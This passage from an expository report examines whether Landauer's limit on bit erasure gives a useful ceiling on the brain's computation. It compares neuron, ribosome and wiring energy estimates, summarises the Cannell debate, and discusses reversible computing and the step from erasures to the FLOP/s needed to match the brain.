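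Entropy production estimated from brain recordings can't replace energy use when calculating a multiple of Landauer's limit. Each recording tracks a few signals averaged over many neurons, which hides almost all the irreversible activity in individual cells. If a scan showed entropy production of 1,000 k per second, the corresponding heat at body temperature would be 4.3 × 10^-18 watts, whereas the brain produces about 20 watts. The formula still holds because it sets only a minimum, but that minimum is far too low to estimate the total heat.

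*In-vivo entropy production of A. subaru* (2026) makes this objection to large-scale measurements in general. It says that irreversibility in brain waves or heartbeats may usefully summarize something interesting, but for reasons other than the link between entropy and energy. A change in irreversibility between rest and a task may therefore reveal something about how brain regions interact, without showing that the brain erased more bits or came closer to the Landauer limit.

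### Ribosomes and DNA

Some processes in living cells do run close to the limit. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, analysed protein synthesis, in which a ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies. The bits are much easier to count here because each amino acid is chosen from 20 kinds, which is 4.3 bits.

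The ribosome draws amino acids from a random mixture and puts them into one prescribed order. This lowers their entropy, so it has a minimum heat, unlike copying onto a blank memory. Kempes and colleagues calculate that minimum as kT ln 20 per amino acid, or 1.24 × 10^-20 joules. The ribosome uses four ATP molecules per amino acid, or 3.17 × 10^-19 joules, which is about 26 times the limit. The paper's abstract rounds this to "about an order of magnitude". Copying DNA uses 12 ATP molecules per nucleotide, which is 165 times the minimum of kT ln 4.

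Even in these well-defined cases, the multiple depends on how entropy is counted. The figure of 26 does not account for amino acids going from floating freely in three dimensions to being arranged in a line. A rough correction, which treats every amino acid molecule as distinguishable, raises the minimum and lowers the multiple to 16. The same correction lowers the multiple for DNA copying from 165 to 16.

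The result also depends on whether the calculation covers one ribosome or a whole cell. So much of the protein synthesis in the smallest bacteria goes to replacing damaged proteins that they use more than ten times as much energy per useful amino acid as the largest bacteria do. Large bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells are all nearly as efficient as a single ribosome.

A neuron's ribosomes are presumably about as efficient as those in other cells, so the large multiples of the limit for spikes and synapses are not a general feature of biochemistry at body temperature. A ribosome processes information one molecule at a time, where it is needed, while a spike has to change the voltage along an entire axon to transmit a signal.

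### Comparing the estimates

The table gives all these figures as multiples of the Landauer limit at 310 kelvin, except for ribosomes and DNA, where it uses the values Kempes and colleagues published for a slightly lower temperature.

| What the estimate covers | Energy | Bits credited | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, information lost to chaos (Sandberg) | 2 × 10^-10 J per spike | 1 | 6.7 × 10^10 |
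| Cortical spike (Carlsmith) | 10^10 to 10^11 kT | 1 | 1.4 × 10^10 to 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Cortical spike (Georgiev and colleagues) | 23.28 pJ | 1 | 7.8 × 10^9 |
| Membrane reset, with inhibition (Levy and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^-11 J | 6 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| Membrane reset, without inhibition (Levy and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^-13 J | 6 | 1.6 × 10^7 |
| Bit learned by a synapse (Karbowski) | 5 × 10^6 kT | 1 | 7 × 10^6 |
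| One synaptic event (Meier) | 10^-14 J | 1 | 3.4 × 10^6 |
| Synapses and cells in the fly retina (Laughlin and colleagues) | 10^5 to 10^8 kT | 1 | 1.4 × 10^5 to 1.4 × 10^8 |
| All sensors at the initial segment (Levy and colleagues) | 1.6 × 10^-17 J | 6 | 900 |
| DNA copying, per unit (Kempes and colleagues) | 9.5 × 10^-19 J | 2 | 165 |
| Ribosome, per amino acid (Kempes and colleagues) | 3.17 × 10^-19 J | 4.3 | 26 |
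| Last sensor to move (Levy and colleagues) | 2.1 × 10^-20 J | 6 | 1.2 |

The table omits Ma and Guo's figure of 1.26 because it depends on an assumed number of erasures, as the previous section showed.

Estimates for neurons range from about 1 to more than 10^11 times the limit. Researchers assign each event between 1 and 6 bits, so nearly all of the spread comes from how much of the neuron's energy they count. Sandberg divides the brain's entire power among its spikes, while Levy and colleagues count only one moving part of one protein, which uses about a ten-billionth as much energy. Both calculations can be right because they answer different questions. The upper rows are the relevant ones for the efficiency of the brain as a whole, since a sensor at the initial segment is useless without the membrane and axon around it.

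Agreement among the neuron estimates on the number of bits is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all count information in signals that physiologists already know how to record. They would all miss the same hidden computation. For the spike in Georgiev and colleagues' calculation to run at the limit, the cell would have to erase nearly 8 billion bits each time it fired, or about a million at each of its 7,000 to 8,000 output synapses. The recordings show no sign of erasure on that scale, and a brain that erased far fewer bits would still run thousands or millions of times above the limit.

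## Whether speed, reliability and wiring raise the practical floor

The multiples in the previous section compare neurons with kT ln 2, the least heat that erasing one isolated bit can release, given unlimited time. A component of a working brain has to finish its operation within milliseconds, get the right result most of the time and pass it on. If these demands raise the minimum energy, the brain is closer to its real limit than those multiples suggest, and the ceiling of 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second is too high.

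Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that the practical floor is well above Landauer's limit. Cannell estimates that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt (eV), or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is 54 times the Landauer limit at body temperature. In the same estimate, a precise analogue multiplication needs thousands of electronvolts more, and every nanometre of wire adds to the total. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its size. The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed this in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023).

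### Reliability

Thermal motion carries a particle over the barrier between two wells with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT) per attempt, where E is the barrier's height. A reliable memory so needs a barrier of many kT. Cannell treats E as the energy a device must use each time it switches. On that reading, using kT ln 2 per switch gives an error probability of exp(−ln 2) = 1/2, which makes the bit useless.

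At room temperature the formula gives an error rate of about 2 percent for 0.1 eV and 2 × 10^-17 for 1 eV. Cannell's figure for 1 eV is 10^-25. At that rate, a chip with 10^10 transistors, each switching 10^9 times a second, would make one error in nearly two weeks. At the formula's rate, the same chip would make about 160 errors a second. Reaching 10^-25 takes 1.5 eV, so if Cannell's reasoning is right, 1 eV is somewhat too low for a modern processor.

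The reasoning depends on equating the height of a barrier with the heat released, and these can be very different. Suppose an operator lowers the barrier between two wells, so that the particle moves freely between them, and then slowly raises the energy of the right-hand well to E. Each small rise takes work only if the particle is in that well at the time, and this becomes less likely as the well goes up. Adding up the steps gives:

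average work = kT × [ln 2 − ln (1 + exp(−E/kT))]

If the energy difference E between the wells is 40 kT, the particle ends up in the wrong well about four times in 10^18, yet the average work is still 0.693 kT. The operator then restores the barrier and lowers the empty well, which takes almost no work. High reliability needs a large energy difference at the end, but very little of that difference turns into heat.

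Experiments support this. The fluorescent particle in the feedback trap, described earlier, sat behind a barrier of 13 kT, but erasing its bit took only 0.71 kT of work. The general formula for erasure also gives a lower minimum work when erasure is less reliable, which contradicts the idea that kT ln 2 is the minimum for a 50 percent error rate.

Cruder procedures use much more energy. If the operator leaves a 40 kT barrier in place and lifts the right-hand well until the particle spills over, this takes nearly 40 kT of work when the particle starts on the right. That happens half the time, so the average is about 20 kT, or 29 times the limit.

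Cannell's four sources for the higher figure were Landauer's 1961 paper and later work by Victor Zhirnov, Michael Frank and Ralph Cavin. Landauer's paper gives a minimum heat "typically of the order of kT" for each irreversible function. It then examines two model devices and three ways they can fail: a switch may not have time to settle, a stored bit may flip later, and even a fully settled device has some chance of being in the wrong state. This analysis shows that those devices need a large energy difference to be reliable, but not that every possible device must turn that difference into heat. Zhirnov's paper is about the barrier of a binary switch, and Cavin's estimates the smallest workable energies for electronic components.

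DaemonicSigil examined Frank's paper most closely. The equation Cannell used comes from a passage that temporarily assumes a device loses all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit. A later section explains that a device can recover part of that energy. Cannell answered that conventional irreversible computers do lose all of it, that *Brain Efficiency* was about such computers, and that "limits for conventional computation" would have been a more careful phrase. The two still disagreed about reliable erasure near kT ln 2, which DaemonicSigil correctly held to be possible in principle.

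For a broad class of machines, however, greater reliability unavoidably requires more energy. In *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing*, Riechers, Boyd and colleagues (2019) studied devices whose controls follow the same sequence forwards and backwards. The clock signal in a microprocessor is one such control, since a square wave looks the same in reverse. They proved that if applying the operation twice would not return the memory to its starting state, the device needs at least about kT ln(1/ε) of work, where ε is the probability of error.

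Resetting a bit to 0 meets this condition only if the bit starts as 1. After two resets, a bit that started as 1 has changed to 0, while a bit that started as 0 is still 0. The average for a random bit is therefore half of kT ln(1/ε).

| Probability of error | Average work to reset a random bit (kT) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 in 10^15 | 17 | 25 |
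| 1 in 10^25 | 29 | 42 |

At the error rates of modern chips, this comes close to Cannell's factor of 50. It also has the same form as Kish's estimate for charging and discharging a logic gate, though it is derived differently. The extra energy is not caused by losing information. A device that cycles through three states, from A to B to C and back to A, loses no information but still needs the extra energy, because two steps from A lead to C rather than back to A. A NOT gate doesn't need it, because flipping a bit twice restores the original.

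A machine can avoid this energy loss by using a control sequence that differs from its own reversal, such as lowering the barrier, tilting the wells, raising the barrier and then removing the tilt. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), which applies the theory to erasure in detail, adds that this saves energy only if the asymmetric control itself uses no energy, which is not the case in present computers.

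It is unclear how far the result applies to neurons. Riechers and colleagues apply it to the copying of genetic information, because molecular machines running on a constant chemical supply count as symmetric in time. Pumps and enzymes in neurons also run on a steady supply, but ion channels respond to a changing voltage, and a spike has a different shape in reverse. The extra energy needed would probably be small either way, because brains tolerate frequent errors. Synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, and at an error rate of one in a hundred even a symmetric device needs only 3.3 times the limit.

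### Speed

The Landauer limit is exact only for an infinitely slow process. For well-designed procedures, the extra heat is inversely proportional to the time taken, so finishing in half the time doubles it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues review theoretical work that finds the best possible procedure when the operator can shape the whole energy landscape at every moment. For a particle that moves by diffusion, the minimum is about:

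extra heat = kT × d² ÷ (2 × D × τ)

Here d is the distance between the wells, D is the particle's diffusion constant and τ is the time allowed. The 2 appears because only half the particles have to move.

For the two-micrometre silica bead in the first erasure experiment, D is about 0.25 square micrometres per second and the wells are about a micrometre apart. The extra heat is therefore at least 0.05 kT for an erasure lasting 40 seconds and about 2,000 kT for one lasting a millisecond. A bead this large has to push through a lot of water, so it is a poor guide to what a molecule could do.

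A protein five nanometres across diffuses roughly 500 times as fast in water at body temperature. If it stored a bit by shifting five nanometres, erasing the bit in a millisecond would release only about 0.0001 kT of extra heat. The extra heat would equal kT ln 2 only if the erasure took about 0.14 microseconds. Even if the surrounding membrane slowed the protein a thousandfold, a millisecond erasure would release only 0.1 kT of extra heat. In experiments, the vibrating lever mentioned earlier has reached the limit in about a tenth of a second.

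A high total rate of erasure doesn't require fast components, since many slow ones can work at once. To reach 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second at a millisecond each, a brain would need 6.7 × 10^18 elements working at any moment. If they were spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres, each would have a cube about 56 nanometres on a side, with plenty of room for a protein. Millisecond operation therefore doesn't by itself lower the ceiling, although this calculation is not a design for a brain.

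Erasing a bit with no chance of error requires unlimited time, energy or complexity in the controls, by an argument related to the impossibility of cooling anything to absolute zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe schemes in which many bits interact while a device erases them together. The extra heat then grows more slowly than the number of bits, so erasing bits together can produce less extra heat per bit than erasing them separately in the same time.

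Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to its energy budget. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and signals travel along axons at up to 100 metres per second, both about a million times slower than in a computer. Transistors running at voltages as low as a neuron's could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons do. But a brain-equivalent device that uses 10 watts at 1 kilohertz would use 10 kilowatts at 1 megahertz and 10 megawatts at 1 gigahertz.

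These figures rest on the assumption that each operation takes the same energy at any speed, so power rises only with the number of operations per second. The limit on erasures per second at 20 watts therefore does not depend on speed. A faster machine has to divide those erasures among fewer components, and Cannell argues that a large, slow memory uses the energy better than a small, fast one.

### Precision

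Many neural signals are analogue, meaning that their size carries information, as with the amount of charge that enters a cell at a synapse. Such a signal consists of separate ions or electrons, and if N of them cross independently, the number varies randomly by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) requires the gap between levels, N/256, to be at least as large as this noise, so N must be at least 65,536.

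Cannell reaches a similar number from information theory, by subtracting the entropy of the noise from the logarithm of N. At the brain's voltage of about 70 millivolts, Cannell gives each carrier an error probability of at least 0.06. With that value, the precision in bits is almost exactly half the base-2 logarithm of N. Each additional bit of precision therefore requires four times as many carriers, the same rule that applied to averaging synaptic inputs in the last section.

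Cannell rounds the number for 8 bits up to 100,000 and assigns about 0.1 eV to each. DaemonicSigil gives the result as about 6,000 eV per multiplication, which fits the unrounded number better. That is 9.6 × 10^-16 joules, or about 320,000 times the Landauer limit, and 20 watts would allow at most 2 × 10^16 such multiplications per second. The table shows how much this ceiling depends on precision.

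| Precision (bits) | Carriers needed | Energy at 0.1 eV each (eV) | Ceiling at 20 watts (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 × 10^20 |
| 4 | 256 | 26 | 5 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 102 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6,554 | 1.9 × 10^16 |

Cannell gives three reasons for choosing 8 bits. Artificial neural networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn. Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, suggest an average of about 5 bits. Digital multipliers begin to use less energy than analogue ones at around 8 bits. Cannell accepts that most synapses have less than 8 bits of precision, but argues that the most precise ones account for most of the energy used because energy use rises steeply with precision.

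The hippocampal measurements of synapse size indicate how finely a synapse can store its strength, but they don't show that it multiplies with the same precision every time a spike arrives. A synapse that often releases nothing transmits a very noisy version of its strength, and the brain may recover the precision by averaging over many spikes or synapses. If a single event has only 4 bits of precision, Cannell's method gives a ceiling of 5 × 10^18 events per second, 256 times the 8-bit figure.

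DaemonicSigil's main objection is that physics doesn't require a machine to multiply with analogue signals. A digital device could discard two 8-bit numbers by erasing 16 bits, which would take about 0.02 eV per bit, or 0.32 eV in total. Even if the random variation in neural signals turned out to be useful, it would not raise the minimum, because taking in random bits from the surroundings can in principle yield energy.

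The gap between 6,000 eV and 0.32 eV depends on reversible logic, because a digital multiplier can approach the lower figure only if it clears all its intermediate results reversibly. The ordinary 8-bit designs described earlier contain 168 to 1,920 transistors. If, as Cannell assumes, each transistor uses 1 eV and needs ten minimal segments of wire at 1 eV each, a multiplication takes roughly 2,000 to 20,000 eV. Cannell's claim that analogue and digital circuits use about the same energy near 8 bits is therefore plausible for conventional hardware.

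In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a commenter asked how a synapse could be close to any thermodynamic limit when each spike releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules and lets thousands of ions into the next cell, all of which the cells must pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse does more than pass on a single bit. It reads a stored strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, and updates the stored value. He also pointed out that the number of ions crossing a typical synapse is close to the 100,000 carriers that the theory requires.

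This match has another explanation. A synapse has to change the voltage of a large area of membrane, which takes many ions whether or not their number carries 8 bits of information. Showing that precision explains the number of ions would require finding that synapses with more ions per event transmit correspondingly finer distinctions.

### Wiring

Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, but real wires and axons release a lot of heat. Cannell argues that much of this heat is unavoidable in conventional signalling.

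Cannell divides a wire into tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. Each tile acts as a tiny computer that copies its input to the next tile, using 0.1 to 1 eV per copy. A reliable signal therefore uses about 100 femtojoules per bit for every millimetre, and a less reliable one about 10 (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Both figures are similar to those for wires on real chips. For the brain, with each fibre averaging 10 bits per second, Cannell gets a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt, which implies about a billion metres of wiring.

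Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, gives a different explanation for the heat. A wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, which the chip charges or discharges whenever the signal changes. The energy lost is proportional to the capacitance and the square of the voltage. For a one-millimetre wire at 0.5 volts, Byrnes's estimate of the capacitance gives about 11 femtojoules per bit. This agrees with Cannell's lower figure without assuming tiles, so the match with real chips doesn't favour the tile model.

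The two explanations imply different limits on how far the loss could fall. Chips use 0.5 volts because ordinary transistors need roughly that much to switch reliably at room temperature, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts for a signal to stand out clearly from thermal noise. The loss is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage a thousandfold would cut the loss a millionfold. This would require a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or switches that respond to about a millivolt, such as microscopic mechanical contacts carrying many electron charges. Byrnes thinks at least some of these ideas are physically sound but doubts that manufacturers will adopt them soon.

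Byrnes also tests the tile model directly. Suppose the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals travel so fast that the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Neighbouring nanometres never hold different values that have to merge into one, so there is no reason to count an erasure for each nanometre.

A commenter on Byrnes's post looked up the Cavin and Zhirnov papers that Cannell took the tiles from. They describe the densest possible processor, in which switches and wires are both about one tile long and each switch drives about four others. The energy per tile reflects the number of electrons needed for all four to receive the signal. For long wires, the papers use the ordinary capacitance formula, as Byrnes does.

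A worked example shows that the proposed minimum is not a law. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation by a contributor called spxtr for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. About nine-tenths of the power turns to heat along the way, but the remaining signal is so far above thermal noise that the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Per nanometre, the loss per bit is about a fiftieth of the Landauer limit.

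The calculation leaves out the transmitter and receiver, which use a lot of power in real equipment, and such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain. But the calculation does rule out a universal minimum energy per nanometre of metal wire. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Cannell regretted calling the bound "fundamental" and described it instead as a trade-off between energy, size and speed. Larger signals, such as radio waves in a cable or light in a fibre, use less energy per unit distance but take up more space.

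A comment under DaemonicSigil's post cites a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, that describes a route to on-chip optical links using about 6,000 eV per bit at any length. A wire's energy use grows with its length, at 0.1 to 1 eV per nanometre, so an optical link would use less energy over distances greater than 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell estimated that replacing all wires longer than 100 micrometres with optical links might halve the total loss, since short wires account for much of the remaining loss.

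Cannell still thinks it is significant that evolution and engineering have arrived at similar figures. The thinnest axons use about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, and axons with a fatty sheath use about 5 × 10^-21, close to the figure for copper wires on chips. The second figure comes from Merkle's estimate of 5 × 10^-15 joules for each one-millimetre jump. Its ratio to the Landauer limit depends on an arbitrary choice of length, since the same axon uses 1.7 times the limit per nanometre and 1,700 times the limit per micrometre. The similarity between axons and wires could reflect a common trade-off, or it could be a coincidence between two systems that both charge capacitors at modest voltages.

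The organiser of the prize contest initially supported Cannell's analysis but later judged the tile model "likely invalid", while still finding many of the design trade-offs sensible. The prizes were for useful technical arguments, not correctness, and the organiser claimed only a layman's judgement. The coaxial cable is still enough to settle the narrow question of wires.

### Laws of physics and facts about hardware

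Only the extra energy for speed is required in every process that erases a bit by moving a particle through a resisting fluid, and it is negligible for molecules working over milliseconds. Reliability provably requires extra energy in devices with time-symmetric controls, and in practice it also does in circuits that discard the energy of each signal. A stream of independent carriers is noisy for statistical reasons, but overcoming that noise takes extra energy only in a machine that computes with such streams and cannot recover their energy. Wiring losses depend on the voltage, materials and size of the wire.

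| What the device must pay for | Energy (joules) | Ceiling at 20 watts (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| One erasure at the Landauer limit | 2.97 × 10^-21 | 6.7 × 10^21 |
| One reset with time-symmetric control, error 10^-15 | 7.4 × 10^-20 | 2.7 × 10^20 |
| One erasure at 1 eV | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| One bit sent a millimetre at 10 femtojoules | 10^-14 | 2 × 10^15 |
| One 8-bit analogue multiplication at 6,000 eV | 9.6 × 10^-16 | 2 × 10^16 |

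The brain may well belong to the class of hardware Cannell describes. Nobody has found a neuron that recovers the energy of its signals, and ions that flow into a cell release their stored energy as heat. If synapses perform 8-bit analogue multiplications, 2 × 10^16 per second is a far more informative upper bound than 6.7 × 10^21. But the lower figure depends on a theory of what synapses do and how precisely they do it. A bound meant to hold whatever the brain's mechanism should still come from dividing the brain's power by kT ln 2.

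## From a ceiling on erasures to a ceiling on required computing power

A limit on erasures is only the first step towards the limit on FLOP/s that forecasters want. The argument that Carlsmith examines gets from one to the other in three steps:

1. The brain erases at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.
2. Each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
3. One FLOP is enough, on average, to reproduce what matters about such an operation.

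If all three are true, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Landauer's principle supports only the ceiling on erasures. The step from erasures to FLOP/s depends on how the brain computes and how well arithmetic can substitute for that computation.

Other averages give other ceilings:

required FLOP/s ≤ erasures per second × FLOPs per operation ÷ erasures per operation

Suppose an average operation takes 10 FLOPs to reproduce. The ceiling then falls to 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s if the operation erases 100 bits, and rises to 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP/s if it erases a tenth of a bit.

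Carlsmith extends the comparison with an old bridge to show how the inference can fail. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge was brick, 100,000 bricks will be enough for a new one. But a steel bridge may have needed hardly any mortar, so the amount used wouldn't show how many bricks could carry the same load. The bricks stand for FLOPs, the mortar for bit erasures, and the steel for whatever the brain does instead of arithmetic.

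### A hard problem that erases nothing

Some calculations are laborious but lose no information. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave Carlsmith the example of factorising a semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes. The prime factors of 221 are 13 and 17, and multiplying them gives back 221. Factorising a semiprime is therefore logically reversible, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for it. Addition, by contrast, loses information because many pairs of numbers have the same sum.

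Finding the factors still takes a lot of work. The simplest method is to divide the number by 3, 5, 7 and so on until one of them divides it exactly. For a semiprime 60 binary digits long, this can take more than 500 million divisions. An ordinary computer would erase many bits in each division, but solving the problem doesn't require erasing any. If part of the brain solved such problems reversibly, we couldn't use a count of its erasures to estimate how many FLOPs could replace it.

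### Running a computation backwards

Demaine and colleagues recount that Yves Lecerf in 1963 and Charles Bennett in 1973 proved that a computer can carry out any calculation, not just factorising, in logically reversible steps.

One way to avoid erasing bits is to build the computer from gates that keep their inputs. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, which are unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the 0. Circuits of Toffoli gates can do everything that ordinary circuits can.

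The drawback is that the machine fills up with intermediate results. Bennett's solution is to run the program forwards, recording every step, and then copy the answer onto blank memory. This copying has no minimum heat. The machine then runs the program backwards, which clears the record without erasing it, as the reversible 4-bit multiplier described earlier does on a small scale. Only the input and the copied answer are left. After factorising a semiprime, the machine can also clear the input by multiplying the factors and using the product to cancel the stored number.

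Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this slows a computer down. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that an algorithm Bennett published in 1989 takes at most two to three times as long as the original program. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020) records a similar view, that the overhead is "not that bad" and most of the difficulty lies in designing the hardware. But Demaine and colleagues call general methods for converting programs "too expensive". They cite one method whose memory use grows as the square of the original program's, and others whose running time grows exponentially.

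Much of this disagreement comes from how much memory the machine has. Consider a program of 1,024 steps. A machine that stores a snapshot of its memory after every step needs room for 1,024 snapshots and takes 2,048 steps to finish and clean up. A simple version of Bennett's 1989 method never holds more than 11 snapshots at once, but it takes many more steps. To advance two steps, the machine takes the first, takes the second, and then undoes the first, so that only the newer snapshot remains. It then applies the same procedure to blocks of two steps, four steps, eight steps and so on. Reaching the end takes 3^10, or 59,049, steps. Copying the answer and undoing everything doubles that, to about 115 times the original number.

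The overhead is therefore modest only for a machine with plenty of spare memory. Demaine and colleagues point out that when memory is limited, storing more intermediate results only delays erasing them.

Programs designed to be reversible often do better than converted ones. Breadth-first search, which explores a network outwards from a starting point, has a version that erases nothing, and its time and memory grow no faster than the ordinary version's. Bellman–Ford, another standard method for finding shortest routes, can also avoid erasing anything, but its memory then grows with the number of points times the number of links, instead of with the number of points alone.

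David Wolpert does not think reversible computing gets around the limit. To use the machine again, its operator has to return it to its starting state. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that this means erasing the old input and everything the machine stored during the computation, and that this erasure "wipes out any energy savings".

Riedel agrees that taking in new inputs and writing new outputs requires erasures. But most interesting computations use much more memory for intermediate results than for inputs and outputs, often exponentially more. In the factorising example, discarding the original number after 500 million divisions would require at most 60 erasures.

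Wolpert's objection would be decisive against a machine that erased its record of intermediate steps, but it is much weaker against one that clears the record by running backwards, because that process has no minimum heat. So it seems that a machine can do an enormous amount of computing for each bit it erases, and Landauer's principle alone cannot turn a limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s.

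### Do brains erase a bit per operation?

The fact that computers can avoid erasing bits is no reason to think that brains do. Riedel notes that the software people write is full of irreversible steps, apart from some reversible procedures such as the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. Factorising a number with irreversible steps would erase a vast number of bits because it takes so many operations.

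Riedel also argues that perception involves discarding information. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry information about it to the eye. The brain has to decide whether to dodge left or right, and it discards nearly all the other information.

This is good evidence that the brain erases information, but not that it erases a bit per operation. Open Philanthropy's published notes for Carlsmith's report cite the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate that the retina takes in 36 billion bits per second and passes on 20 million. Discarding the difference takes about 10^-10 watts at the Landauer limit. If 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach the brain's synapses every second, the retina discards less than a hundredth of a bit per spike. Riedel's reply to Wolpert supports the same conclusion, because if inputs are small compared with the intermediate work, discarding them cannot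 provide one erasure per operation.

The intermediate work before a neuron resets is a better place to look for erasures than the reset, which clears only a running total. By the time it resets, the neuron has merged about 2,500 synaptic events, by Levy and colleagues' figures, into a single voltage, with no record of which synapses contributed. If each signal was uncertain by at least one bit, and each synapse cleared its own copy separately, the neuron would release at least the heat of one erasure per signal.

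Carlsmith thinks resets of this kind may occur under many different theories of how the brain computes. However, he warns against relying on them too much, because someone who already knows what a neuron computes can estimate the FLOP/s directly, without a physical limit.

Kaplan's estimate of about one erasure per operation draws on intuitions about simple operations on small amounts of information. In principle, an image can go through a complicated series of transformations without any information being erased, but Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that he expects this to raise the required computing by only a small factor.

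Christiano objects to treating erasure as the default. If evolution had found components that computed reversibly, brains might have relied on them from the start and never needed to convert irreversible programs. Suppose proteins could directly multiply a list of numbers by a large table of adjustable weights, the central operation in artificial neural networks. To do this without erasing anything, they would have to use a multiplication that a second multiplication could undo. One such kind, called unitary, preserves the overall size of the list, as a rotation preserves the length of an arrow. Christiano says that unitary multiplications are as useful for deep learning as unrestricted ones, so Landauer's principle is no reason to think such proteins impossible. An argument against them would need a different basis, such as doubt that proteins could work consistently and flexibly enough.

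Kaplan doesn't find unitary multiplication a helpful example of what the brain might be doing, and Christiano doesn't claim that brains contain such proteins. But the example shows that the assumption of one erasure per operation needs evidence from biology.

### What one FLOP can replace

Even if each operation in the brain erases a bit, reproducing that operation could take more than one FLOP. But Riedel and the reversible-computing researcher Michael Frank both suggest that logic operations, such as a single AND, would be a better unit than FLOPs. One FLOP per erased bit then looks generous, since a conventional processor can use hundreds of gates for one 8-bit multiplication.

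Some of what neurons seem to do also takes little computation to imitate. Artificial neural networks often compute a unit's response by replacing negative totals with zero, which Christiano points out takes less than a FLOP. He also doubts that the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron's membrane is more useful for general computing than simpler models, since it is hard to name a task that depends on its extra detail.

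The assumption fails completely if the goal is to copy the brain's physics. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). A glass of water contains about 8 × 10^24 molecules, so simulating one second takes about 8 × 10^39 updates, each requiring many FLOPs. Yet a glass of water at room temperature erases no bits and gives off no net heat.

For the same reason, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating the brain's individual molecules doesn't conflict with Landauer's principle, although it is more than 10^21 times the erasure ceiling. The simulation would track collisions that make no difference to what a person thinks or does. The bound can apply only to the FLOP/s needed to match the brain's performance.

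Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed for less extreme simulations. Simulating spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, and simulating the brain's electrical activity in detail would take 10^22 FLOP/s, about 1.5 times the ceiling. In an informal poll they took at a conference on brain emulation, both were among the three levels of detail that attendees thought most likely to be needed. If the brain's abilities do require 10^22 FLOP/s, the brain must get more than one FLOP's worth of computing from every 0.69 kT of energy it uses.

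Another high figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Scaled up to 10^11 neurons, their network would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is below the ceiling, but real neurons could not be doing the same calculation in irreversible 8-bit arithmetic, because at 8 erasures per FLOP they would erase 8 × 10^21 bits per second, more than 20 watts allows. Carlsmith gives the figure little weight, partly because a smaller network might be enough.

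An operation that takes the brain little energy but a computer many FLOPs is harder to rule out. Wolpert notes that the brain can carry out some operations directly through its biochemistry, and that these might be difficult to simulate in silicon. Christiano describes an extreme case in which a neuron could in principle receive a logical formula through its synapses and fire only if some combination of true and false values made the formula true. The simplest way to check is to try every combination, and 70 variables have about 10^21 combinations. The neuron would take in a few hundred bits and put out one, but a computer might need an astronomical number of FLOPs to do the same work.

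Christiano doesn't believe neurons do anything like this, and is very sceptical that one cortical neuron could even recognise handwritten digits. Kaplan adds that neurons do not differ greatly between species, and that it seems implausible that animals with very few neurons carry out large computations inside each one. Anyone who thinks human neurons do so has to explain when that ability evolved.

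These arguments are about biology, as is the condition on which Riedel accepts the bound. He thinks it very reasonable to infer that fewer than 10^22 FLOP/s would match the brain, provided that the brain's computing is digital or analogue and that a digital computer can simulate it with modest overhead. He gives a small probability to this condition being false and would find that "fairly shocking".

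### Counting heat instead of erasures

Another version of the argument assumes that each useful operation dissipates at least 0.69 kT, rather than that it erases at least one bit. Dividing 20 watts by 0.69 kT still gives 6.7 × 10^21 operations per second, so if one FLOP is enough to reproduce each operation, the ceiling is the same.

The new assumption is easier to satisfy, because an operation can release that much heat through friction, electrical resistance or leakage without erasing anything. The original argument would not apply to a device that factorised numbers reversibly, but the new one would, unless the device also wasted almost no energy.

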